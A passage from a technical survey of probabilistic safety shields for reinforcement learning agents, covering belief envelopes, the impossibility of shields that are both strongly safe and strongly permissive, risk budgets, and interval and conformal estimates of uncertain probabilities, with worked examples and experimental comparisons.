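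Boxes can be noticeably larger than the set of possible beliefs. Suppose there are four states, and the history allows either the belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) or the belief (0.3, 0.5, 0, 0.2). An action that the base shield permits in only the first two states scores 0.8 under both. The box allows 0.3 to 0.5 for each of the first two states and 0 to 0.2 for each of the others, so it also contains (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), where the action scores only 0.6. With β = 0.7, the shield would block the action even though it scores above the threshold under both possible beliefs. More complicated shapes would fit more tightly, but each extra side requires another linear program at every step. Even with boxes, an aircraft model with 16 states needs 32 programs per step just to compute the new limits.

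### Sampling beliefs instead

Scarbro and Mangal also propose a variant that needs less computation. It keeps a collection of individual beliefs, 500 in their experiments. At each step the program draws 100 random sets of observation probabilities from the intervals, uses them to update the beliefs by Bayes' rule, and keeps a limited number of the results. An action passes if it scores at least β under every belief in the collection.

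Each sampled belief is possible, but the sample may miss the worst one, so this variant can allow actions that should be blocked. For example, after two "clear" readings, the lowest possible probability that the way is clear is 0.979, so with β = 0.98 the vehicle should wait. But only beliefs very close to the worst case fall below 0.98, and if the program draws none of them, the shield lets the vehicle go. More samples make this less likely but don't rule it out, so the envelope's guarantees don't apply to this variant.

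### What the shield guarantees

Scarbro and Mangal prove two results about the envelope shield. The first holds for any base shield. If the true observation probabilities lie in their intervals, whenever the envelope shield permits an action, the base shield would permit it in the true state with probability at least β, given everything the agent has observed.

The second extends this to H steps. It assumes that:

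- the model is finite and its transition probabilities are correct;
- the starting belief gives no probability to states outside C;
- the agent takes only actions that the envelope shield permits;
- from any state in C, any action on the base shield's list leads to a state in C with probability at least γ.

Then, with probability at least λ over the data used to build the intervals, the system stays in C from step 0 to step H with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. The second probability is over runs of the system with the shield built from that data. An unlucky dataset can produce a shield for which the bound (βγ)ᴴ is false, and the bound stays false however many times the system is run with that shield. The probability of drawing such a dataset is at most 1 − λ.

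The proof also requires that a run that has left C can't return, a condition the theorem doesn't list. At each step, the proof relies on the base shield permitting the action with probability β given the history. For the proof to work, this must hold given both the history and the fact that the run has never left C.

The bound can fail, as in this example where β and γ are both 0.5. The first action leads with equal probability to a state A inside C or a state X outside it, and the agent can't tell which. The second action leads from X back into C, but from A it always leads out. The base shield permits the second action in X, so that action scores 0.5 and passes. No run stays in C for both steps, although according to the theorem the probability of doing so is at least 0.25², or about 6%. A designer can fix this by adding a flag to the state that records whether the run has ever left C,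 and by having the base shield permit no actions once the flag is set.

With that repair the bound holds, but it shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows. For γ = 1 and β = 0.99, it is 82% over 20 steps and 37% over 100. To guarantee 95% over 20 steps, β would have to be about 0.9974.

The true probability of staying safe can be much higher, because the bound subtracts up to 1% for every step, even steps on which the agent takes no risk. The vehicle that waits for three "clear" readings and then goes ahead has taken four steps, so its guarantee is 0.99⁴, or about 96%. Only the last step carried any risk, and the vehicle took it when the way was at least 99% likely to be clear.

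## Whether limits on single actions can bound the risk of a whole run

A guarantee about single steps becomes weaker as the steps add up, even for agents that see the true state and shields whose models are exactly right. Scarbro and Mangal's bound shrinks for this reason, not because the state is hidden.

### How permitted risks add up

When δ = 0.5, the δ-shield permits both risky actions on the two-junction route. The total risk is then 0.271, which exceeds the threshold of 0.2. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) keeps the same rule.

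A longer route makes this worse. At every junction, the risky action has a minimal risk of 0.19 and the careful one 0.1, so the shield always permits the risky action. If an agent takes it at each of ten junctions and then makes the crossing, it faces a 10% risk eleven times, and its total risk is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 0.69.

A designer could make the limit strict enough to keep the total risk acceptable. If the shield lets no action raise the minimal risk by more than δ, the total risk over n choices is at most V_min(s₀) + n · δ. For ten junctions, keeping this bound within a threshold of 0.2 requires a δ of at most 0.01. The risky action raises the minimal risk by 0.09, so this shield would block it at every junction, even though taking it once would give a total risk of 0.19. Any limit of 0.09 or more would permit the action at all ten junctions.

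Heck and colleagues prove that no δ strictly between 0 and 1 is safe in every environment, because even a single permitted action can push the risk above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, the safest action has a risk of 0.1 and another has a risk of 0.2. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits the riskier action, since 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1, and taking it once brings the risk to twice the threshold.

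Nobody disputes that the total risk of a run can exceed the threshold even when each action stays within its limit. Jansen and colleagues conceded this in 2018, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that an agent may still reach states where the shield's limit doesn't hold, because the shield has no memory. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues criticise the δ-shield for having no formal guarantee. It is harder to say whether a better shield could keep the total risk below the threshold without blocking acceptable behaviour.

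### What information a shield has

Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes the history of the run and the agent's current choice, and returns the choice that the agent carries out. A choice assigns a probability to each action, so tossing a coin between two actions counts as one choice. The history contains earlier choices as well as earlier actions, so it shows that the agent tossed a coin even though only one action followed.

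The shield does not receive the policy as input, so it has no information about what the agent would have done if the run's random outcomes had been different.

A shield allows a policy if it never changes the policy's choices. The shield is strongly permissive if it allows every policy that meets the threshold, and strongly safe if every policy meets the threshold after the shield's corrections.

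On the vehicle's route, a shield with memory can achieve both as long as the agent never randomises. It blocks the risky action at the second junction if the agent took it at the first, and permits everything else. The only policy it changes is the one with a risk of 0.271. But memory doesn't solve the problem for agents that choose at random, as many learning agents do.

### The impossibility theorem

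Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield has both strong safety and strong permissiveness. In their example for a threshold of 0.5, the agent is sent at random to a left or a right state, with equal probability. From either one, it can take a safe action or one that always leads to an unsafe state.

| Policy | Action in the left state | Action in the right state | Total risk |
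|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | safe | safe | 0 |
| Left-only | fatal | safe | 0.5 |
| Right-only | safe | fatal | 0.5 |
| Reckless | fatal | fatal | 1 |

Suppose a shield had both properties. Strong safety requires it to reduce the reckless policy's total risk to 0.5 or less, so it must change the fatal choice in at least one of the two states.

If the shield changes the choice in the left state, it must also change that choice for the left-only policy. When a run reaches the left state, both policies have produced the same history and propose the same action, so the shield receives the same inputs and must give the same output. But the left-only policy meets the threshold, so the shield has interfered with an acceptable policy and isn't strongly permissive.

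If the shield changes the choice in the right state instead, it interferes with the right-only policy in the same way. A shield must make one of these two changes, so no shield can have both properties. Replacing the fatal action only some of the time also changes an acceptable policy, so it doesn't help.

For other thresholds, Heck and colleagues add another random event before the fork. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the run could reach the fork with probability 0.1, crash immediately with probability 0.05 and otherwise end safely. The total risk is then 0.05 plus a tenth of the risk at the fork. This is at most 0.1 exactly when the risk at the fork is at most 0.5, so the same proof applies.

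The vehicle runs into the same problem once it randomises. Suppose it tosses a coin at the first junction to decide between the risky and the careful action. If it takes the risky action at the second junction only when the toss gives "risky", the total risk is 0.1855. If it does so only when the toss gives "careful", the total is 0.19. Both are within the threshold of 0.2, but taking the risky action at the second junction in both cases raises the total to 0.2305. The shield sees the result of only one toss, so it can't distinguish this last policy from the two acceptable ones.

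Some environments may still allow both properties. Where the theorem applies, more computing power or a longer memory can't help, because the missing information is about a part of the policy that the current run will never reveal.

### Assuming the best or the worst

A shield can still have one of the two properties in full and a weaker form of the other. Heck and colleagues construct two such shields. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have taken the safest actions on the branches that the run didn't take, and the pessimistic shield assumes that it would have taken the most dangerous ones.

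Both keep a running total. Let s₀, s₁ and so on be the states that the run has visited, and let d_k be the agent's choice in state s_k, including the one it now proposes. Let p_k be the probability of reaching s_k along this exact path, given the choices made so far. Q_min(s, d) is the risk if the agent makes choice d in state s and is as careful as possible afterwards, and Q_max(s, d) is the risk if it is as reckless as possible afterwards. The totals are

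incurred risk = Σ p_k · (Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k))

incurred safety = Σ p_k · (V_max(s_k) − Q_max(s_k, d_k))

The incurred risk is how much the agent's choices along this path have added to the minimal risk, and the incurred safety is how much they have taken off the maximal risk. The factor p_k is needed because a risky choice that arises in only a tenth of all runs adds a tenth of its risk to the total.

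The optimistic shield permits a choice if the incurred risk is at most ν − V_min(s₀), the extra risk the threshold allows. The pessimistic shield permits a choice if the incurred safety is at least V_max(s₀) − ν, the reduction needed to bring even the worst policy within the threshold. Otherwise, each shield restricts the agent to the safest actions.

At the fork, both limits are 0.5. A fatal action in the left state has an incurred risk of 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, so the optimistic shield permits it. The same calculation applies in the right state, so the shield also permits the reckless policy, which has a total risk of 1. The pessimistic shield blocks the fatal action in both states because its incurred safety is zero. This reduces the total risk to 0, although half of all runs could have ended in a fatal action without exceeding the threshold.

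For the coin-tossing vehicle, the optimistic shield's limit is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The toss adds 0.045. The risky action at the second junction brings the total to 0.0855 if the coin came up "risky" and to 0.09 if it came up "careful". Both are below 0.1, so the shield permits the risky action in either case and allows the policy with a total risk of 0.2305. The pessimistic shield requires an incurred safety of at least 0.071, but the toss provides only 0.0405, so the shield blocks the toss and makes the vehicle drive carefully at the first junction. The vehicle can then take the risky action at the second.

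The optimistic shield is strongly permissive. If a policy meets the threshold, its total extra risk across all branches is at most ν − V_min(s₀). The incurred risk counts only the branch that the run took, so it can't exceed this limit. But the shield is safe only in the weak sense that, at any point in a run, some policy that meets the threshold could have made the same choices so far.

A symmetric argument shows that the pessimistic shield is strongly safe. Once cautious choices along one branch have lowered the maximal risk enough, the policy meets the threshold whatever it does on other branches. The shield is weakly permissive, meaning that it interferes only when some policy that exceeds the threshold could have made the same choices so far.

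Neither shield helped much in Heck and colleagues' experiments. The pessimistic shield was about as permissive as the classical one. The optimistic shield allowed nearly all the choices of an agent moving at random through a corridor with a pit. Even with a threshold of 0.05, the agent fell in with probability 0.73, almost the same as without a shield.

### Dividing the allowance between branches

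A shield can be safe without assuming the worst case if it fixes in advance how much risk to permit on each branch. At the fork, it could permit the fatal action with probability up to p in the left state and up to 1 − p in the right state. The total risk is then at most 0.5 · p + 0.5 · (1 − p) = 0.5, whatever the agent does.

Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, meaning it is strongly safe and no safe shield allows all the same policies and at least one more. With p = 1, the shield at the fork allows the left-only policy but not the right-only one. With p = 0 it does the opposite, and with p = 0.5 it allows neither but permits an even gamble in each state. None of these shields is more permissive than the others overall. The best choice depends on where the agent can earn more reward, which the safety model doesn't include.

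The paper proves that every MDP has a saturated shield, and that each saturated shield allows every policy that the pessimistic one does. The general proof relies on the axiom of choice, which asserts that an object exists without giving a way to find it. If no run can return to an earlier state, there are finitely many possible sequences of states and actions, and a designer can compute a saturated shield by linear programming. For other MDPs, the paper describes a way to approach a saturated shield step by step.

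### Building a shield from logs

The offline method starts with a log of what the agent tried to do and a shield that permits only the safest actions. Each log entry consists of a history and the choice the agent proposed next. The program takes the entries one at a time, provisionally adds each to the list of permitted choices, and calculates the highest risk that any agent could then reach. It keeps the entry if that risk is within the threshold and removes it otherwise.

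The program calculates this risk backwards. Where a history has no permitted entries, the shield would allow only the safest actions, so the risk there is V_min. For each earlier history, the program averages the risk over the possible random outcomes of each permitted choice, then takes the highest average.

Suppose the log at the fork begins with a fatal action in the left state. The program permits it because the highest possible risk becomes 0.5. If the next entry is a fatal action in the right state, the program rejects it because permitting both would raise the risk to 1. If the entries were reversed, the shield would permit the fatal action on the right instead. An unimportant choice early in the log can therefore use up the risk allowance needed for a more useful one later. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early entries with another shield.

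The shield is safe after every log entry. For every choice the program has examined, its decision also provably agrees with that of some saturated shield. The shield therefore approaches a saturated one as the log grows, but it may not become one in finite time.

The online method doesn't need a log. In the first episode the shield permits only the safest actions, and after each episode the program adds the proposed actions that it can safely allow. The shield therefore blocks each new risky choice the first time and may permit it from the next episode on.

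Updating the shield during the episode, as soon as the agent proposes something new, would be quicker but would break the guarantee. If chance takes the reckless agent to the left, the program calculates that permitting the fatal action there gives a risk of 0.5, and permits it. If chance takes the agent to the right, the program starts from the same initial shield, calculates the same risk and permits the fatal action there. Either shield would be safe if the designer used it for every run, but the program permits the fatal action on whichever branch the agent reaches, so every run ends in an unsafe state. The shield must be fixed before the agent reaches either branch, so updates have to wait until the episode ends.

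A permission based on a logged history applies only after that same history. Heck and colleagues therefore also build memoryless shields, whose permissions apply whenever the agent reaches a given state, regardless of how it got there. As before, the program adds choices one at a time and keeps each one only if the total risk stays within the threshold.

Rules for single actions can bound the risk of a whole run if the designer chooses them together, as in a memoryless shield. On the ten-junction route, such a shield could permit the risky action at the last junction and block it at the other nine, for a total risk of 0.19. The δ-shield can't do this because it applies the same test at every junction, regardless of what it permits at the others.

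### The shields compared

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on the corridor, two drone delivery tasks and a power management problem, where a device has to serve requests before its battery runs out. The models have between 15 and about 87,000 states. For each model, they used a greedy agent trained only for reward, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices and an agent that chose at random. They tested each agent with three thresholds, for a total of 36 combinations. The table shows six of them, with the risk of reaching an unsafe state followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

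| Model, agent and threshold | Risk without a shield | Additive δ-shield | Online shield | Offline shield | Memoryless shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0.479, nearly all | 0.047, 84% | 0.050, 85% | 0.044, 84% |
| Power management, random, 0.05 | 0.131 | 0.131, nearly all | 0.005, 83% | 0.006, 84% | 0.037, 99% |
| Corridor, greedy, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% | 0.100, 20% | 0, 2% |
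| Small drone task, greedy, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.240, nearly all | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% | 0.054, 24% |
| Small drone task, timid, 0.2 | 0.014 | 0.014, nearly all | 0.009, 81% | 0.011, 86% | 0.001, 64% |
| Large drone task, greedy, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% | 0, 16% |

The greedy agent in the power management model is the clearest case of risks adding up. Nearly every choice it made passed the δ-shield's test, but the total risk was still almost ten times the threshold. The additive δ-shield left the risk above the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations. In the corridor with a threshold of 0.1, it was instead too strict and left all of the permitted risk unused.

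The online shield's figures come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, while a model checker calculated the δ-shield's. This makes the online shield look somewhat better than it is, probably because the simulations miss later accidents. In the power management model, the optimistic shield left nearly all of the greedy agent's choices unchanged, yet its simulated risk was 0.165 instead of 0.479. The offline shield is a fairer comparison because its figures also come from the model checker. It kept the risk at 0.050 and allowed 85% of choices, so the advantage over the δ-shield is real.

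The δ-shield did well in several cases with a threshold of 0.2. In the large drone task, it reduced the greedy agent's risk from 0.912 to 0.139 and still allowed 92% of its choices, far more than the offline shield. In the small drone task, it barely restricted the timid agent, which was already safe. A designer with a finished agent and a correct model could calculate the agent's total risk with a δ-shield and use the shield if that risk is acceptable. During training the policy keeps changing, so the risk calculated for one version is a poor guide to the risk of the next.

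How much a memoryless shield allowed depended on the environment. In the power management model, it often allowed more than the offline shield because each permission covered many histories. In the large drone task, it allowed the greedy agent only 16% of its choices, no more than the classical shield did.

The offline shields used a million steps of logged behaviour, but in most cases about 40,000 steps were enough to come close to the best result. Only the shield for the greedy agent in the small drone task needed more. The log made no difference for the random agent in that task, whose offline shield allowed only 72% of its choices even after a million steps and with a threshold of 0.2, the same as the classical shield. A random agent seldom repeats a long history, so most of what the program learned probably never applied again.

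Agents that are still learning may have a similar problem. Each update to an agent's neural network slightly changes the probabilities of its actions, which are part of the history. The program reduces this problem by also permitting mixtures of choices it has already permitted after the same history. But these experiments used fixed policies, so they don't show how quickly the method works for a policy that keeps changing.

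The online shield required a modest amount of computation. In tests with the greedy agent and a threshold of 0.2, it handled between 700 and 1,800 choices per second, including the simulation, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. It was slower because it has to update its list and solve a small linear program to check whether a choice is a permitted mixture. It slowed further with longer episodes, falling in the small drone task from 2,200 choices per second with episodes of 10 steps to 300 with episodes of 200.

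The online shield also needed up to 432 megabytes of extra memory, while the classical shield and the δ-shields needed less than 14. The number of different histories affected memory use more than the size of the model did. For example, the small drone task, with 1,859 states, needed more than four times as much memory as the large one.

### Agents that declare their budgets

The shield with a risk budget appears to contradict the impossibility theorem. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the budget method to uncertain probabilities, and its abstract claims that the shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. Such a shield would seem to have both strong safety and strong permissiveness.

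This is because the budget shield receives more information. Before the next state is drawn at random, the agent must assign a budget to each possible next state. At the fork it starts with a budget of 0.5, and a fatal action needs a budget of 1. An agent following the left-only policy assigns 1 to the left state and 0 to the right, and an agent following the right-only policy does the reverse. The reckless agent would have to assign 1 to both, which the shield rejects because the average exceeds 0.5. When a run reaches the left state, the budget shows whether the agent has given up the fatal action on the right.

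This resolution is an inference from the definitions in the two lines of work, and neither proves it. Heck and colleagues' shield has to evaluate a policy from its history and current choice. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that for every safe policy, some policy that also declares suitable budgets complies with the shield and earns at least as much reward, up to a small error. The agent's declaration is an extra output that Heck and colleagues' definition doesn't include, so both results can be true.

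The agent can't gain from a false declaration, because the shield enforces the budgets whatever the agent later proposes. If the agent assigns a budget of 0 to the right state and then reaches that state by chance, it must take the safe action.

Saturated shields and budget shields both divide the risk allowance among branches before the random outcome is known. The designer or the order of the log determines the division in a saturated shield, whereas the agent chooses it in a budget shield. An agent that learns from reward can move its budget to the branch where taking risk earns the most reward, which no fixed division can do for every agent.

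How much this helps depends on how much the agent may declare. In ProSh, the model-free method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent assigns budgets to its actions, but a fixed rule passes the same surplus to every next state. If a crash costs 1, there is no discounting and the estimates are exact, this rule gives each side of the fork a budget of 0.5. The agent may then take the fatal action with probability 0.5 on each side, as with the saturated shield for p = 0.5, and the shield changes both the left-only and the right-only policy.

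The budget method also requires the agent to produce the extra output and learn to use it well. This is reasonable for an agent that trains with the shield from the start, but a finished controller from another company or a human driver has no such output. A shield for either of them can use only the history and the current choice, so the impossibility theorem applies in full.

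## Whether the probabilities behind a shield can be trusted

A risk budget holds the vehicle's total risk at 20% only if each dangerous step has a 10% chance of causing a crash. If the true chance is 12% at both junctions and at the crossing, a thousand vehicles that use up the same budgets will have about 237 crashes instead of 200. The shield still enforces every budget correctly, because its theorem covers only the risk calculated from the model's probabilities.

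Designers usually estimate these probabilities by counting. For the adversary that went north in 30 of 40 cases, this gives a probability of 0.75, but the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.59 or as high as 0.87. A shield that uses only the 0.75 ignores this uncertainty. Several newer shields account for it by planning for the worst value that fits the data.

### Bounds on a sensor's error rates

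Scarbro and Mangal start from sensor readings labelled with the true state. For each state and each possible reading, they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability. At 95% confidence, the upper end of the interval is the rate at which a count no higher than the one observed would occur 2.5% of the time. The lower end is defined the same way, using counts no lower than the one observed.

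If a sensor makes no misreadings in 100 trials, the upper end p of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its error rate solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives about 3.6%. A thousand trials without a misreading would lower it to about 0.37%. Intervals that are usually narrower, such as Wilson's, can miss the true rate more often than their stated confidence allows, especially when that rate is close to 0, as it is for a good sensor, or close to 1.

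The shield's guarantee depends on every interval being correct. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is no more than the sum of their individual error probabilities. The taxiing aircraft has 16 states and 16 possible readings, so there are 256 intervals. To be 95% confident in all of them, the designer can allow each one an error probability of 5% / 256, or about 0.02%. This raises the upper bound on the probability of a misreading that never occurred in 100 trials from 3.6% to 8.8%. If the designer allowed each interval a 5% error probability instead, the sum would be 12.8, and the union bound would give no guarantee because a probability can never exceed 1 anyway.

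Scarbro and Mangal note that the union bound is cautious, because the counts for one state come from the same images and so have related errors. Assuming that the errors are independent raises the allowance per interval only from 0.0195% to 0.0200%. A method that treats all the readings for one state together could be less cautious.

They also compared the guarantee with simulated runs. For the aircraft with β = 0.95, the guaranteed probability of 20 steps without a failure is about 36%. The aircraft avoided failure in 66% of runs when the program drew the sensor's error rates at random from the intervals, and in 73% when it searched the intervals for the rates that caused the most failures. The second figure should not be higher than the first. Chance could explain the difference, since each figure comes from 200 runs, but the program also tested each candidate set of rates on only five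 runs during the search, so the 73% is not a reliable worst case. In every test the true error rates lay inside the intervals, so the experiments don't show what happens when they lie outside.

### A shield from a fixed dataset

Scarbro and Mangal assume that the transition probabilities are exact. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) estimate them from data in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from existing records without trying actions itself, and the shield uses the same records. The shield's designer must know which transitions are possible, which states are unsafe and which states the agent should reach, but not how likely any transition is.

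For each action in each state, the program estimates the probability of every outcome and puts a margin around it:

margin = √( ln(2 / α) / (2N) )

N is the number of times the records contain that action in that state. α is the error probability for one transition, which is (1 − λ) divided by the number of transitions. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. The result is an interval MDP, which gives a range for each transition probability.

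The program then calculates the risk of each action, meaning the probability of failing to reach a target safely. It works backwards from the unsafe states, as for an ordinary MDP, but at every step it uses the most dangerous probabilities that fit the intervals and add up to 1. The shield permits an action if its worst-case risk is below a limit θ.

The vehicle model has six unknown transition probabilities. These are the probabilities of crashing and of not crashing, for the risky action at each junction and for the crossing. Suppose 10% of the recorded attempts at each step ended in a crash, and the designer wants 90% confidence in the whole model.

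| Records of each step | Interval for the crash probability | Worst-case risk of the risky action at the second junction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 to 25.5% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% to 14.9% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 8.5% to 11.5% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% to 10.5% | 19.9% |

The action's true risk is 19%, so a limit of 20% should permit it, but this shield blocks it until there are about 77,000 records of each step. With Clopper–Pearson intervals, about 17,000 records would be enough. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter intervals are possible and chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity.

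The theorem guarantees, with probability at least λ over the records, that every action the shield permits has a true minimal risk of at most θ. Like the δ-shield, this shield doesn't bound the total risk of a run.

The theorem also assumes that every state has an action that meets the limit. If a state has none, the program permits the actions closest to the limit, and the theorem no longer applies. This exception matters most when data are scarce. One of the test environments, Frozen Lake, is a slippery grid of 64 cells, with four actions per cell and up to three outcomes per action. At 90% confidence, an action with 20 records has a margin of about 49 percentage points. Few actions could meet a 20% limit with margins that wide, so with small datasets the program probably used this fallback for most decisions.

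Another, smaller gap is that Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency, but the program centres its intervals on a smoothed estimate, which pulls the probabilities of an action's outcomes closer together. The inequality therefore doesn't exactly guarantee the stated confidence, and strong smoothing could move an interval away from the true value.

### Improving an existing controller

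Galesloot and colleagues combine their shield with safe policy improvement, a family of methods that start from the controller that produced the records. They look for a new policy that, with high probability, earns at least as much reward as the old controller, minus a small margin. "Safe" here means only that the new policy is unlikely to do much worse than the old controller, so if the old controller crashes often, the new policy may too.

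The main method, SPIBB, keeps the old controller's probability of choosing any action that appears only a few times in the records. It gives the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

The shielded version first corrects the old controller by removing its forbidden actions and sharing their probability equally among the permitted ones. If the controller goes left with probability 0.5, ahead with 0.3 and right with 0.2, and the shield forbids right, the corrected controller goes left with probability 0.6 and ahead with 0.4. SPIBB then improves on this corrected controller and never gives probability to a forbidden action. SPIBB's performance guarantee is now relative to the corrected controller, which may collect less reward than the original.

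Each experiment was repeated 1,000 times in four environments, and rewards were averaged over all runs and over the ten worst. In a PAC-MAN maze with about 118,000 states, the average for the ten worst shielded runs was higher than the average for all unshielded runs, for every size of dataset. In Frozen Lake, the shielded methods almost never produced a policy with a negative reward, but with little data the policy avoided the holes and never reached the goal. Shielded and unshielded methods became similar as the datasets grew.

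These results support the shield as a way to avoid bad policies when data are scarce. They are weaker evidence for the guarantee, because the paper infers safety from rewards instead of reporting how often each policy reached an unsafe state. The old controllers were also easy to improve on, because they chose actions at random half of the time in three environments and 95% of the time in the fourth.

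In some environments, the corrected controller became worse with more data. When data was scarce, wide intervals made the shield much stricter than its 20% limit suggests. As the intervals narrowed, more actions met the limit and the controller took more risk. A limit that suits a small dataset can therefore be too lenient for a large one.

### Learning the probabilities while exploring

An offline shield can't protect the agent while the records are being collected. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that is updated as the agent learns. The designer again knows which transitions are possible. As the agent explores, the program counts the outcomes. Every 1,000 episodes, it re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield.

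The researchers compare three estimates: a single smoothed probability for each transition, the Hoeffding interval, and their default, an interval calculated as if the designer had added a few imaginary trials to the data. If the default interval starts at practically 0 to 1 with a strength of ten imaginary trials, its lower end is calculated as if none of the ten ended in a crash, and its upper end as if all of them did. After 100 crashes in 1,000 real trials, the interval runs from 100/1,010 to 110/1,010, or 9.9% to 10.9%.

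This interval is far narrower than the Hoeffding interval of 5.1% to 14.9%, so the shield becomes useful sooner. But it is too narrow to account for chance variation in the data. If the true crash probability is 10%, about one dataset in six gives an upper end below 10%, and the shield then uses too low a crash probability. All three estimates approach the true probabilities as the amount of data grows, but only the Hoeffding intervals have a guarantee for a finite amount of data.

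The designer also chooses how to use the interval. Suppose an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower bound and permits it. The optimistic shield gives up the worst-case guarantee so that the agent can learn more.

Even a robust shield gives no guarantee during early learning. At first almost every action looks too dangerous, so the shield permits only those that look nearly as safe as the safest one. The agent also takes random actions in 5% of steps, and the shield doesn't check them.

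This gap is deliberate. A robust shield treats an untried action like one that often ends in an accident. If the shield also controls exploration, the agent may never collect the data that would show the action to be safe. In two of the five test environments, agents that could explore only permitted actions missed better routes. This is a serious weakness for a system that learns on real hardware, since the shield is least reliable when the agent has little data.

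The tests used a risk limit of 5% over the next 100 steps. The table shows the average results of 100 repetitions with the default settings.

| Environment | Reward of the final policy | Unsafe episodes of the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Ant passing a predator | 5.27 | 4.4% |
| Grid with sinkholes | 57.05 | 3.7% |
| Choice between two roads | 5.12 | 0% |
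| Checkpoints near a gravity well | 8.27 | 4.0% |

Without a shield, the final policy earned more reward but was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes on the two roads and 99.2% near the gravity well. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent near the gravity well earned a reward of 19.86 and was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes. Uncertainty about the probabilities therefore reduced the reward there by more than half, with little difference in safety.

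The aircraft exceeded the 5% limit. The other aircraft moves at random, so the program needed more data to predict it, and the shield mostly relied on its fallback. Robustness may even have made things worse. The agent first found an imperfect route and collected many records of it. That made the route look safer than others the agent had hardly tried, so the shield kept the agent on it.

How often the program updates the shield also affects reward and safety. Near the gravity well, updating every 250 episodes led to a reward of −2.32 and no unsafe episodes, while updating every 2,000 led to a reward of 12.92 and 8.2% unsafe episodes. For the ant, the more frequent updates led to a lower reward and more unsafe episodes. Each update changes which actions are available, so the agent has to adapt its policy again.

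*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) claims safety throughout learning under stronger assumptions. The designer starts with a trusted backup controller and a set of states in which that controller can keep the system forever. The program uses Gaussian processes to learn how the system moves and to predict the next state with a margin of error. The agent may act freely only if the model predicts that, with high probability, the backup controller could then return the system to the trusted set. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

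If the probability of failing to return is at most ε_t at step t, the total risk is at most the sum of the ε_t. To keep the total to at most 5% over 1,000 steps, the designer can allow 0.005% per step. Early in training, the protection comes from the backup controller, so this method mainly suits systems that engineers already know how to stabilise. The predictions are also approximate, because the program replaces the true distribution of future states with a bell curve.

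### Sets of candidate states

A different approach leaves the sensor's error rates out of the shield. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) have the neural network output a set of candidate states instead of one estimated state. They use conformal prediction to make the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, called the coverage.

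The method needs calibration images that the network didn't see in training. In the standard version, the program scores each image by how little probability the network gave to the true state. With 825 images and a coverage of 95%, it takes the 785th lowest score as the cut-off. For a new image, it builds a set of every state whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that no ordering of the 826 images is more likely than another, its true state's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 826 scores. The set therefore contains the true state with probability at least 785/826, or just over 95%.

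The shield permits an action only if a base shield would permit it in every candidate state. Suppose the candidates are "centred" and "slightly left", and the base shield permits only going straight when the aircraft is centred, but going straight or right when it is slightly left. The aircraft must then go straight. If the candidates are "far left" and "far right", the two states may have no permitted action in common, in which case the shield blocks every action.

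The base shield limits each action's minimal risk over a fixed number of steps to r. The paper proves that if the run starts safely and never gets stuck, the probability of an accident within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. This holds because an action's risk includes the chance of an immediate accident, so the agent survives each step with probability at least 1 − r. For r = 10% and 20 steps, the bound is 88%, which is too weak for most uses.

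More importantly, the theorem applies only if the agent sees the true state. Scarbro and colleagues want the conformal shield to guarantee that each permitted action has a risk of at most r with probability equal to the coverage, but they don't prove that it does.

The shield was tested on a simulated robot that follows the centreline of a taxiway. The test used 5,500 images of the robot in random positions and divided its possible positions and headings into 15 states. A model checker calculated the results for runs of up to 30 steps. With 95% coverage, the robot generally failed less often and completed more runs than with a shield that trusted the network's best guess. With 99% or 99.5% coverage, it failed even less often but completed fewer runs, because the larger sets often left it stuck.

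Scarbro and Mangal later compared the conformal shield with their belief envelope, which tracks every belief that fits the data. At the settings with the fewest failures, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and completed 2%. The envelope failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. The conformal shield probably got stuck so often because it uses only the latest image and treats all candidates alike. The comparison assumed that the images came from the same distribution as the calibration data, so it didn't test this assumption, which is the one critics question most.

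### How a shield disturbs its own data

Coverage is an average over the images in the calibration data, and a shield changes which images the agent sees. Suppose 90% of the calibration images come from near the centreline, where the sets contain the true state 98% of the time, and 10% come from near the edge, where the figure is 70%. The overall coverage is 95.2%. If the shielded aircraft spends half its time near the edge, coverage falls to 84%, even though the camera and the network have not changed.

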